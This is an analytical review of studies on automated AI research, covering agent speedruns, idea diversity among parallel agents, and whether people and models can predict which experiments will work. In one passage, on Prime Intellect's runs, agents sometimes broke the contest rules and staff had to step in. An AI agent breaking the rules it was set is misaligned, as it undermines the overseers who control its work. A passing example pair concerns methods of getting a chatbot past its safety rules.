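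METR also interviewed two people who had set 25 records between them. Both had spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and neither thought experience had made new improvements quicker to find, because better intuition only made up for a shrinking supply of ideas. Their many failures resemble trial and error, but each had spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs across all their records, or roughly $300 per record. One often began by inspecting a trained network for something odd, such as a weight stuck at zero, then formed a hypothesis and tested it. One of the two said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." METR's best agents spent thousands of dollars on experiments for gains worth one or two human records. METR attributes some of this waste to its own set-up, which gave each agent 32 GPUs at all times. People's working hours also cost money, but the gap in experiment costs is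 still at least tenfold.

### Low and high apples

Cunningham and Shetty offer a simple model of the difference between agents and people. Possible improvements are apples on a tree. People can reach every apple, but an agent can reach only a fraction λ of them, though it may pick those faster and more cheaply. The share of apples left on the tree is:

λ × e^(−h − a) + (1 − λ) × e^(−h)

Here h is spending on people multiplied by the rate at which they find apples, and a is the same product for agents. The first term covers the low apples, which people and agents can both pick, and the second covers the high apples, which only people can pick.

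Suppose λ is 0.6 and an agent finds reachable apples five times as fast as a person for the same money. If each works alone, the agent has found 38% of all the apples after a fifth of a unit of spending, and the person 18%. After one unit, the agent has found almost 60% and the person 63%. After two units, the agent is still at 60% and the person is at 86%. Running the agent again therefore can't replace more human work, even if its first run achieved as much as a week of human work. A better agent can reach more of the apples, so each new generation should bring a burst of progress that soon slows.

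In this model, people and agents both find apples at random within their reach, and finding one doesn't help them decide where to look for the next. People's advantage is that they can produce ideas agents never would, so the model includes judgement in producing ideas but not in choosing among them. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that people can direct their search and that this might change the results.

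METR's July runs partly fit the model. Cunningham and Shetty had roughly estimated that agents could match between a week and a month of professional work on such problems. METR estimates that a 1% speed-up took about 16 hours of human work, so its best agents matched only two or three days of it. The starting recipe already contained at least one improvement made by an agent, and the model predicts smaller gains in that case.

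However, the runs do not show a firm ceiling. Gains from the newer models kept growing roughly with the logarithm of spending, into the thousands of dollars, as they would with random draws from the exponential distribution in Evenson and Kislev's model. An agent that slows down may have run out of reachable ideas, or it may be searching a pool where better ideas get steadily rarer. Low apples are also hard to test for, because they are defined as whatever an agent can pick. METR's ratings of depth are more useful for this because they do not depend on who found the idea.

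### Variety and crowding

If progress comes largely from search, the variety of the trials should matter. In *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025) examined about 11,000 attempts by AI agents at 75 machine learning competitions. They measured how evenly each agent's first five ideas per task were spread over different kinds of model. Agents with more varied ideas won medals more often, with a correlation of 0.57. But agents using stronger language models also produced more varied ideas, so the correlation alone can't show that variety helps.

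They therefore ran an experiment on 22 of the competitions, telling some agents to propose similar ideas. The share of attempts that won a medal fell from 45.5% to 38.6% with one search method and from 47.0% to 38.6% with another. About half of this drop came from two competitions in which the restricted agents kept trying the same model, T5, and could not get it to finish in time. The unrestricted agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other ideas to try. So variety helped largely by giving agents alternatives when they could not carry out an idea, rather than by leading them to a better idea that nobody would have expected.

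Many agents working at once can easily lose this variety. *Dear autonomous researcher* (Fantl, 2026) reports an experiment in which Averroes Labs let 120 agents each choose an AI safety project. Their choices overlapped as much as if each agent had picked at random from about 60 equally likely projects. At that rate of overlap, 120 agents would cover only about 52 different projects, and more than half would duplicate another agent's choice.

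The remedy was to add chance. Each agent divided the field into a few options, weighted them by how promising they seemed and used a random number generator to pick one, then repeated this within the chosen option until it had a concrete project. The choices then spread over the equivalent of about 890 projects, enough for 120 agents to cover about 112 different ones. Listing the options and taking the favourite did not clearly help. Agents sometimes draw a project they consider second-best, and Averroes Labs could not measure how much is lost as a result. But if every agent has the same favourite, the hundredth agent to choose it adds little, however good the project is.

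Agents that share information can still duplicate each other's work. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a run in which four agents shared notes while improving a program that reads XML files. Within 13 minutes, two of them had separately built the same two features, and neither duplicate raised the best score. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) finds that when groups of agents write research proposals, frequent communication makes them settle on similar ideas too early, and larger groups bring diminishing returns. A group of agents can therefore search much less of the space than its number of experiments suggests.

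### Judgement learned from the literature

One objection to treating these loops as trial and error is that they still rely on human judgement, through the changes the language model proposes. Changing random characters in a training script nearly always breaks it. A language model proposes changes that make sense because its training data includes papers, code and discussions in which researchers explain what worked. Autoresearch's 3% hit rate is low for a person but far higher than blind variation over all possible programs would achieve.

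Prime Intellect's experiments support the objection. In one session, its two agents could pursue only ideas that passed a novelty check, and they failed to improve on the baseline. In the other sessions, they could read other contestants' submissions, and they set new records by combining and tuning methods from them. A human contestant contributed Contra-Muon, an optimiser that became important to the best recipe. The Claude agent found it only after staff had restarted a stalled run. Staff stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on progress, but sometimes because an agent had broken the rules or become stuck on one method.

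Agents cut off from the internet did not produce new methods either. In August 2026, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reported 153 runs by 18 models that had no access to other people's submissions. The best model, Claude Fable 5, closed 82% of the gap between the starting recipe and the human record. Opus 4.8, the strongest model in METR's July runs, closed only 39%, so METR's runs already understate what agents can do. But every successful ingredient resembled something in the literature, and nearly all the models found the same ones. No submission counted as "invented" in TasteVal, another test of research agents.

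In the August runs, results depended on which model proposed the trials as well as on how many it ran. The best and worst models finished more than 500 steps apart, while two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after a day. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 stayed ahead when Prime Intellect compared the models after equal numbers of experiments. Prime Intellect attributes the gap to how the models ran and interpreted their experiments, since their ideas were so similar. Weaker models rejected a whole family of methods after one bad run, or took a crash in their own code as proof that the idea was poor.

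These systems show that people don't have to choose each change, provided the model has learned from enough earlier research and the test is sound. But they aren't strictly undirected search, and they give little support to the stronger claim that chance alone would have found the methods they combine.

### When checking is cheap

Judgement saves less money when trials are cheap. In the earlier example, a judge with an r of 0.3 shortlisted ten ideas out of 100 and so saved 17 trials. If ranking the ideas took a researcher two days, at the $150 an hour that METR assumes, the ranking would cost $2,400 and pay for itself only if each trial cost more than about $140. Prime Intellect's runs used 1.4 GPU hours on average, which costs a few dollars, so running the extra trials would have been cheaper. If each trial cost $1 million, the same judge would save $17 million.

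The test must also be reliable. If one in 20 useless changes passes by luck, a search that tries 700 useless changes will keep about 35, more than autoresearch kept in total. Repeating each trial removes most of these errors but multiplies the compute needed, which may be impractical for a large model.

Cunningham and Shetty therefore expect agents to do well at improving prompts and the software around a model, where each attempt can be tested quickly. They expect less in pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text, because testing whether a change still helps at full size is expensive. METR notes that accurately measuring the effect of some pre-training changes may take millions of dollars of compute. Some research has no score at all. AI as Normal Technology, a publication sceptical of fast automation, argues that tests of research agents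 mostly cover narrow tasks with easily verified answers, whereas success in open-ended research is often unclear.

Laboratories can save compute by testing ideas on small models first, and this sometimes works very well. Muon worked well on a network with 124 million parameters, and it is now used in Kimi K2, which has a trillion, about 8,000 times as many. But most of the tweaks that win a speedrun will never be tested on a large model, because someone has to decide which of them are worth the compute.

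## Predicting which idea will work before testing it

Anyone deciding which changes should get compute has to predict their results. Since 2025, several groups have measured how well people and language models can make these predictions.

### Twenty-five experts and 45 pairs of ideas

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues collected pairs of ideas with the same goal, such as two methods of getting a chatbot to break its safety rules. Each pair came from a conference paper that had compared both ideas on at least three benchmarks (standard tests). The idea that won on more benchmarks counted as the better one. A language model then summarised each idea without mentioning any results.

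Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, and assigned five to each of five topics. The researchers had written an average of 18.6 papers each, and 68% had published on the topic they judged. They spent about nine minutes on each pair of ideas before naming the one they expected to perform better. The majority vote of the five experts was right on 22 of 45 pairs, or 48.9%, about as often as random guessing would be.

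With only 45 pairs, chance can shift the score considerably. The standard error of a score near 50% is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 45), or about 7.5 percentage points, and the 95% interval around 48.9% runs from roughly 35% to 63%. A panel with modest skill could easily produce that score. If each expert were right 55% of the time and they made unrelated errors, their majority would be right 59% of the time, which is inside the interval. In the earlier calculation, an accuracy of 55% was enough to make ten tests worth 17. The result is evidence against much higher accuracy. If each expert were right 60% of the time, the majority would be right 68% of the time, and the chance of a score as low as 22 out of 45 would be less than 1%. For a single judge, a test needs nearly 200 pairs to have a good chance of distinguishing 60% accuracy from guessing.

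Wen and colleagues also report that the best expert on each topic scored 60%, which they treat as a ceiling on human performance. But they picked these experts by their scores on the same pairs. If five people guess independently on nine pairs each, the best of them gets 6.2 right on average, or 69%, so a score of 60% is not evidence of skill. The experts do seem to have answered almost independently, as this comparison assumes. An individual's answer matched the majority's 75% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare with the agreement between conference reviewers. But each expert's own vote counts towards the majority, so even five people tossing coins would match their majority 69% of the time.

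These experts also had a harder task than a researcher deciding what to do next. Both ideas in each pair had made it into a paper, so researchers had already dropped the ones that looked hopeless or failed at once, and judges' predictions correlate less with results among the ideas that remain. The 45 pairs may have been unusually hard even for published ideas. Wen and colleagues call them a challenging subset in their introduction, although their method description mentions only sampling from five popular topics. Their prediction system got 77% right on the full test set and 64.4% on these pairs. It would score that low on a random sample of 45 pairs only about one time in 25.

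The experts were also judging strangers' ideas from a summary. Someone who has worked on a problem for months knows what has already failed and can try a small version of an idea before committing to it. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) similarly lets an automated judge run quick pilot experiments before it picks the better of two solutions. The human result is therefore mainly evidence about first impressions, and suggests that they are little help in choosing between two respectable ideas. It leaves open how well researchers judge problems they know closely.

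### The results were partly predictable

The experts' failure is weaker evidence for the trial-and-error view because a language model predicted most of the results. Wen and colleagues further trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 pairs of past ideas and let it search for papers published before June 2024. Every test pair included at least one idea published after that date. The system got 29 of the experts' 45 pairs right and 77% of the full set of 1,585.

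The comparison on 45 pairs is weak evidence, because two equally good judges with unrelated errors would differ by seven or more pairs about 17% of the time. The larger test is much stronger evidence, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Training raised accuracy on new pairs to 77%, which corresponds to a foresight correlation of about 0.75. That would be impossible if nothing knowable beforehand affected which idea wins. The summaries and the earlier literature must have contained useful information that the experts either didn't have or didn't use well.

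That information may not be about what makes a method work. Authors mostly publish comparisons that their own method wins, so a system could score well by learning to recognise which method is theirs. Wen and colleagues tested several such shortcuts. Their system was about as accurate when the older idea won as when the newer one did, and adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing idea barely affected it. They then had a language model suggest hundreds of other shortcuts and checked 289 of them. Where a shortcut favoured the losing idea, the system still scored 68.5% on average, compared with 81.3% where the shortcut favoured the winner. Superficial features may therefore account for some of the accuracy, but probably not for most of it.

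Wen and colleagues tested the system on 33 unpublished ideas, which avoid the bias towards published successes. Each idea was paired with the existing method it was supposed to beat, and the system correctly predicted which would do better in 21 pairs, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in 12. Always picking the existing method might also have done well if most of the new ideas failed.

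Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 scored 52%, and OpenAI's reasoning models of the time did little better. Wen and colleagues describe this as no better than guessing, but they showed the models every pair in both orders and counted a changed answer as wrong, so a model that guessed at random each time would score only 25%. The experts judged each pair once, so they would have scored 50% by guessing.

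In May 2026, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan showed in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* that a much smaller model can learn the task. They built 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards, which rank methods by benchmark score, and trained an 8-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen3. Under the same strict rule, its accuracy rose from about chance to 77.1%, while the much larger GPT-5 scored 61.1% without this training. The small model was right on 71% of the pairs whose results were about one standard deviation apart and 86% of those about two apart.

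However, most of its training and test ideas came from the same leaderboards and the same years, so its training data often included results for similar methods on the same benchmark. The best version scored 67.5% on Wen and colleagues' test set. On 705 pairs from recent leaderboards outside language processing, no version scored above 49.1%, and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. These scores are still well above 25%, but much of what the small model learned seems to apply only to one field.

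Training models to write explanations didn't help either group much. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own explanations, its accuracy fell to 48%. Mule and colleagues trained models that wrote out reasons and stayed fairly accurate, but one of their best versions began to generate explanations that an idea was better because it was more recent, even when the descriptions contained no dates. The reasons a model writes may therefore have little to do with how it reaches a correct prediction. Similarly, Shazeer introduced a useful activation function without knowing why it worked.

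Unlike the people who read for nine minutes, the trained models had seen thousands of past comparisons. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the value of such a record directly in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*. They gave a model the results of pre-training experiments from three projects and had it choose among changes to a fourth, based on Qwen3. With these records, the model's selection regret, the gap between the change it chose and the best available one, was 78% lower than without them. Across 13 language models, adding research knowledge could improve the rankings more than switching models or allowing longer reasoning.

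If foresight comes largely from such records, somebody has to run many experiments before anyone can have much of it. A group that has run them can then choose its next experiments better than a newcomer with the same compute, so the experiments have value beyond the improvements they produced.

### Predicting how much an idea will help

Predicting which of two ideas is better doesn't show whether the difference is large enough to matter. Bansal and colleagues therefore asked models for numerical predictions, as *TasteVal* (2026) also does for experiments from its own research runs. They began with middling solutions to eight past competitions on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests. Three AI models proposed changes to these solutions and wrote the code. Half of the changes were meant to improve the score, and the rest were meant to look reasonable but make it worse. Removing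 failed runs and unusable predictions left 269 ideas.

Five models then predicted the new score from the existing code and each proposed change. To compare different contests, Bansal and colleagues measured every change in score in standard deviations of the real changes in that contest. The table gives R², the square of the foresight correlation, which is the share of variation that predictions and results have in common. The last column is R² divided by the column before it.

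| Model | R² | Predicted the right direction | Average predicted change per unit of real change | Average real change per unit of predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.21 | 0.62 |

The best model's R² of 0.49 corresponds to picking the better of two ideas about 75% of the time. Unlike Wen and colleagues' system, the model had no special training for the task. However, the effects of tweaks to a Kaggle solution are probably easier to predict than whether a new research idea will work.

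All five models underestimated large effects. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of about 1.2 standard deviations. Even ideal forecasts would underestimate the largest effects, because these are partly due to luck, which can't be predicted. An ideal forecaster with an R² of 0.49 would predict only 0.49 units for each unit of real change, while Claude Opus 5.5 predicted 0.61. If anything, the models' forecasts were too large, since the last column shows that the real changes were on average smaller than the predicted ones for every model.

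Accuracy also varied greatly between contests. Claude Opus 5.5's predictions had an R² of 0.94 in a contest on detecting abusive comments and 0.39 in one on identifying dog breeds. GPT-6 Astra's ranged from 0.81 in one contest to 0.02 in another. In a contest on predicting which requests for a free pizza succeed, one idea was to record whether the giver's username was known, which is an obvious clue to whether anyone gave a pizza. Claude Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of 2.96 standard deviations, and the real gain was 2.75. In the dog breed contest, GPT-6 Astra suggested a much stronger penalty on large weights in the starting classifier, which it predicted would do harm. Claude Opus 5.5 predicted a loss of 1.29 standard deviations, but the score improved by 1.00.

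Some features of the study make the models look better than they would in ordinary research. Asking for bad ideas as well as good ones makes the results vary more, which makes them easier to predict than if all the ideas seemed promising. The tasks were also small, with every run limited to 15 minutes. However, each idea ran only once, and the noise in single runs limits the R² that even a perfect judge could achieve.

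The study is also relevant to Branwen's claim that tiny details decide whether an idea works. Bansal and colleagues had two models separately write code for the same 66 ideas, and the results for 58 of them differed by no more than a quarter of a standard deviation. Most of the exceptions were ideas that left important choices open or runs that went wrong, such as one that stopped before training finished. So on small, well-understood problems, how well an idea works depends mainly on the idea itself rather than the details of the code. But Branwen was talking about training new kinds of network, where details may matter more.

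Some proposers come up with better ideas than others, even before anyone ranks them. When asked to improve the score of a starting solution, Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded with 88% of its ideas, GPT-6 Astra with 62% and Kimi K3 with 52%. Improvements were easy to find because the starting solutions were mediocre, but all three models worked on the same contests. Researchers therefore use part of what people call judgement while thinking of ideas, and testing how well judges rank a finished list doesn't measure that part.

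Slightly older models did worse on a similar task. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 18,438 pairs drawn from 895 complete Kaggle solutions that AI agents had written. DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the better solution 61.5% of the time, compared with 50.8% for a rule that always chose the more complex one. In a comparison of inputs, it scored 56.7% when it saw only the code and 61.3% when it also read a description of the dataset. Adding a description of some other dataset instead made almost no difference, so the gain came from relating the method to the data. When the model ranked longer lists, its ranking had a correlation of only about 0.23 with the true one.

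Even this limited foresight was useful. Zheng and colleagues built an agent that predicted which candidates were best and ran only those. It explored 3.2 times as many candidates as an agent that had to run them all, reached good solutions about six times faster and ended with scores about 6% better. This fits the earlier calculation that using a judge who is right 60% of the time helps as much as running nearly three times as many experiments. Neither Kaggle study tested people, so they can't show whether an experienced engineer would predict better than the models.

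### Ratings before and after the work

Wen and colleagues took the 33 unpublished ideas from a project that followed ideas from proposal to finished experiment. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) report the project's results in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*.

In this project, the organisers randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea within their preferred topics, and the researchers spent an average of 103 hours each carrying out their idea. Other researchers had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had produced the other 24. The 43 researchers could adjust details such as the choice of dataset but not the central method.

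Experts rated every idea from 1 to 10 before anyone tried it. 58 reviewers then rated the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average rating | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

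The experts had expected the AI ideas to work better by more than a point, but the AI ideas ended up more than half a point behind. With so few projects, that final difference could be due to chance, but the much larger fall in the AI ideas' ratings is unlikely to be. A funder who relied on the first ratings would have favoured the AI ideas and gained nothing. Si and colleagues found that reviewers considered more factors once they could see the experiments, and noticed weaknesses that were not apparent in the written proposals.

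Si and colleagues describe the correlation between ideas' ratings before and after testing as weak in most cases, and for excitement about the AI ideas it was moderately negative. The steady averages for the human ideas don't show that experts can tell which of each other's ideas will work, because an average can stay the same even if the best-rated ideas fail and the worst-rated succeed.

Several things could make the correlation understate the experts' foresight. Reviewers disagree with each other, which adds noise to both sets of ratings, and 43 ideas are too few for a precise estimate. The project also did not let researchers drop or rework a method after a disappointing first result, as they normally would. Still, the correlation is consistent with the result from Wen and colleagues. Experts learn little about how well somebody else's idea will work from reading a short description of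 it.

### Agreement with other experts

Carrying out every idea takes a lot of resources, so other tests compare a judge's assessments with human opinion. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for research on AI safety, which aims to prevent harm from AI systems. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

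Baig and colleagues measured how often each researcher's preferences matched those of colleagues outside the pair. Before the discussions, they matched 53% of the time. After discussion, agreement was 68% among preferences that researchers felt strongly confident about but 49% across all preferences, so most of the increase came from selecting the confident answers. Confident preferences already had 59% agreement before discussion, and the rise to 68% is based on only 65 comparisons.

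The final benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had scored one at least two points above the other on a five-point scale. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with these choices 77% of the time. Their estimate compares scores from different people for the many pairs where no other researcher had scored both proposals. On the 50 pairs where one other person had scored both, agreement was 83%. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, reached 60%, and nearly all the others were close to chance.

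Nobody carried out the proposals, so these figures measure how often researchers agree, not how often they are right. Judges with useful foresight can still disagree often. If two judges are each right 60% of the time and make unrelated errors, both are right in 36% of cases and both are wrong in 16%, so they agree in 52%. The initial 53% is therefore about what we would expect from two judges good enough to nearly triple the value of a group's experiments, but it is also close to what we would expect from two guessers. High agreement wouldn't show that researchers are right either, because they can share the same mistakes.

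The recorded discussions better explain why researchers differ. In 23% of disagreements, they had different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work in new settings. In 21%, they weighed a proposal's importance, novelty and practicality differently, which no experiment could fully settle. In another 17%, one of them had misread the proposal. A reader of the LessWrong post on *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. More time might have prevented some of these errors, as it might have in the study by Wen and colleagues, who recorded nine minutes per pair.

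Proposed ideas can also be compared with the papers a field later publishes. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six language models the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025. The models wrote more than 90,000 proposals, and the researchers measured how much these overlapped with papers that appeared in 2026. The proposals overlapped with the 2026 papers about 26% as much as those papers overlapped with each other in the works they cited, and 18% as much in their ideas. The proposals shared problems with the papers far more often than methods. Generating up to 17 times as many proposals from the same models raised the overlap only slightly.

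But a proposal can differ from what a field went on to publish and still be good, so Zhong and colleagues also had 11 reviewers assess 192 documents without knowing which were AI proposals and which were based on real papers. On a scale of 0 to 100, the reviewers rated the papers' expected success at 71 and the proposals' at 50. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest model in the test, matched the most human ideas but received the lowest ratings from human reviewers.

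This could be a sign of human foresight, because researchers had already tried the ideas in the papers and would rarely have written up the failures. However, the reviewers also identified 86% of the AI proposals as AI-written, so they may have marked down the style or expected less of a machine.

How well judges agree may also depend on what they are judging. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) describes SnyderBench, a political science test in which nineteen models proposed studies of American politics. Doctoral students and AI models compared the proposals with condensed versions of highly cited papers by the political economist Jim Snyder. Nearly all the leading models released in 2026 beat the published papers on study design, whereas GPT-4 did so only 9% of the time. The graders still thought that most models' research questions were less valuable than those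 in the papers.

But the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were good. Hall and Myers wonder whether question quality in their field is a meaningful target at all. If AI research is similar, researchers could have real tactical taste that experiments can confirm, while their strategic taste would remain partly shared preference until the results came in years later.

### Forecasts in other sciences

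In neuroscience, Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues built a similar test, BrainBench, which presents two versions of a published abstract that differ only in the results. Language models picked the real version 81% of the time on average, and human experts 63%. Wen and colleagues consider this an easier task than theirs, because a judge only has to recognise which result fits the rest of the abstract. Even so, the experts' score shows that specialists can predict results in their own field better than chance.

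*SciPredict* (2026) covers experiments across the natural sciences. Language models predicted 14% to 26% of outcomes correctly, and experts about 20%. These scores are much lower than those on pairs, but the two are not comparable because guessing between a pair gets 50% right. The models were also poor at identifying which of their predictions were right, so a laboratory would struggle to know when to rely on them. By contrast, Zheng and colleagues found that a model's stated confidence tracked its accuracy in the Kaggle comparisons. Giving the models background knowledge improved their predictions in *SciPredict*, much as records of past experiments helped in the study by Wang and colleagues.

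Experts have done better at forecasting some behavioural experiments. In a 2018 study by the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope, 208 academics predicted how hard people would work at a simple typing task under 15 incentives. The average of their forecasts was close to the real results and more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Academics with more citations or higher rank did no better than their colleagues. As a group, the experts predicted the amount of effort better than non-experts did, but they were no better at ranking the incentives, and ranking is the skill a researcher needs when choosing between ideas.

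In the study by Wen and colleagues, by contrast, combining five experts' votes brought no visible benefit. The experts may have known too little about the ideas for combining their votes to help much, or five votes on 45 pairs may have been too few to show a benefit.

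## Choosing each next experiment on a fixed budget

The result of one experiment usually changes which one is worth running next. If cleaner training data barely improves a model, the researcher may turn to the learning rate instead. Researchers who ranked ten ideas and tested them in that order regardless of the results would waste much of what they learned from the tests. A person could be mediocre at predicting any single result and still do well over twenty experiments by learning the right lesson from each.

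*TasteVal* (Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn, P-Zero Research, October 2026) is the most direct test of this skill. It gave people and AI models the same research problems, computing time and assistant to write the code, then measured how quickly each made progress.

### Separating the choice of experiments from the coding

In most tests of research agents, a model that picks a good experiment but writes faulty code gets the same poor score as one that picks a bad experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore split the work between two roles. The person or model being tested is the "Researcher", who describes experiments in words and interprets the results. The "Coder", always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs all the code. The Coder isn't told whether a person or a model wrote the description, and its instructions forbid it to fill in missing decisions, draw conclusions or suggest what to try next.

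Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that the answers can't leak, but they describe one they did not use. The Researcher must select 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages. A fixed script trains a small language model on the selection. The score is how badly that model predicts clean text, averaged with equal weight for each language, although the pool holds 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin and only 12 million of Zulu.

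An attempt at this task would go as follows.

1. The Researcher describes a first experiment. In the paper's illustration, each language gets an equal share of about 55.5 million tokens, with no filtering, so the model reads the Zulu pages between four and five times.
2. A monitoring program checks the description and sends it back if the Coder would have to make research decisions of its own.
3. The Coder runs the experiment on one H100, a powerful AI chip, and reports the nine scores. The Researcher can watch the training curve and cancel the run.
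4. The Researcher decides what to try next, such as removing menus and cookie notices or giving Zulu a smaller share.
5. This continues until the chip has been busy for 40 hours or 120 hours have passed on the clock. Thinking time does not use up any of the 40 hours.

The Researcher sees scores only on a validation set, which is data for checking progress. At the end, the Researcher picks one final result, which is judged by its score on a separate, hidden test set. This penalises anyone whose settings just happen to suit the validation data.

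Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts with research experience related to their tasks, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. The experts directed the same Coder under the same limits, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the task's baseline.

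This baseline is demanding. The 24 experts averaged three per task across eight tasks, and the best of three draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. Each model's result is instead an average over six attempts per task, so a model that equals the baseline has probably done better than a typical expert in the group.

### The compute multiplier

The compute multiplier is how many times less compute one researcher needs than another to reach the same result. In *TasteVal*, the comparison is with the best expert:

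compute multiplier = compute the expert needed to reach a score / compute the model needed to reach it

In Jaffe and Sherburn's example, the expert finishes with a score of 1 after using all 40 GPU hours. The model reaches 1 after 20 hours and finishes at 1.5. Its compute multiplier is 40/20 = 2. Jaffe and Sherburn always compare two runs at the weaker run's final score, because both runs reached it. The model's extra half point therefore doesn't affect its multiplier.

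The multiplier is below 1 when the model is weaker. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, has a multiplier of 0.07, so the best experts needed about 7% of its compute, or just under three hours, to match its final score. The averages over attempts and tasks are geometric, so a model twice as efficient as the expert on one task and half as efficient on another gets a multiplier of 1.

This method can't distinguish between very weak models, because an expert's first experiment may beat all of them. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the oldest models with GPT-4 and the newest with Claude Opus 5.0, then convert the results into expert units. For example, if GPT-4 has a multiplier of 0.03, a model that needs a quarter of GPT-4's compute has a multiplier of 0.12. The conversion rates vary up to ninefold between tasks, so comparisons between very weak and very strong models are rough.

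The unit also assumes that experiments run one after another. A researcher with a multiplier of 2 gets the same result in half the time on the same chip. A second chip would not be an exact substitute for that multiplier, because a researcher can't use the result of one experiment to design another that runs at the same time.

### What researchers achieved with the same budget

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026. The table shows some of them at their main settings, with the final score rescaled so that a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the best expert gets 1.

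| Researcher | Experiments proposed per attempt | Compute multiplier | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| o1 | 23 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 44 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 37 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Best human expert per task | 49 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25 | 1.60 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 24 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

The best model's multiplier is about 85 times GPT-4's, whereas every multiplier would be close to 1 if results depended only on how much compute a researcher had. GPT-4 proposed more than three times as many experiments as Claude Opus 5.5, and still had nearly 70 after the monitor rejected about 16, so the better researchers did not simply fit more experiments into the budget. The count is only a rough guide to how much each researcher tried, though, because an experiment can include several training runs.

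In a side test that gives a better comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn let Claude Opus 4.8 choose the experiments and write the code alone. It carried out roughly three times as many training runs in the same 40 hours as when it worked through the Coder, but its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 with the Coder, a difference well within the margin of error.

*FML-bench* (2026), the paper behind the 18-task benchmark mentioned earlier, also separates the choice of experiments from their execution. It compares six research agents that use the same code editor and experiment runner but differ in how they generate ideas, select the next one and learn from earlier results. Agents that converged early and explored in a focused direction tended to do better, while neither the amount of compute nor the variety of solutions correlated with performance. More elaborate strategies did not reliably do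 better either. In the competitions that Audran-Reiss and colleagues studied, variety helped mainly when agents could not get an idea to run, so it may matter less when execution is reliable. Six agents are too few to settle this.

The 85-fold gap is strong evidence that throughput is not all that matters. It suggests that GPT-4 would need 3,400 GPU hours to match what Claude Opus 5.5 does in 40, but nobody has tested this, and more time might not help GPT-4 much. Older models such as o1 often failed to improve substantially on their first solution and spent the rest of the budget adjusting that solution's settings. Only 21% of GPT-5's attempts improved after the first 30 hours, compared with 43% for Claude Fable 5.1.

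*TasteVal* also didn't test a program that chose experiments at random for 40 hours. Its deliberately weak solution is only a single entry, and GPT-4 isn't a substitute for random search because even a weak language model was trained on text about machine learning. The test therefore shows that some researchers use a budget far better than others, but not how much better than chance the best of them do.

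### Differences between skilled people

The gap between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 5.5 is more like the gap between a beginner and an expert than the gap between two good researchers. GPT-4 often could not describe an experiment clearly enough for the Coder to run it. Two people at a leading laboratory can both do this and both know the standard methods, so the difference between them must be subtler.

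Jaffe and Sherburn mention "a large variance in human performance" in an appendix but give no figure for it. Even a figure would be hard to interpret, because each of the 24 experts made only one attempt. If one expert needed half as much compute as another on the same task, the first might have had better judgement or might have been lucky. Distinguishing skill from luck would require several attempts by the same people at several tasks.

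Effort alone can make a large difference. Claude Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.58 when set to think briefly, 0.97 at a medium setting and 1.29 at the maximum, so thinking longer made the same model, with the same knowledge, about twice as efficient. A twofold difference between two experts might likewise reflect how many hours they worked. The median expert worked for 67 hours, and none reached the 120-hour limit.

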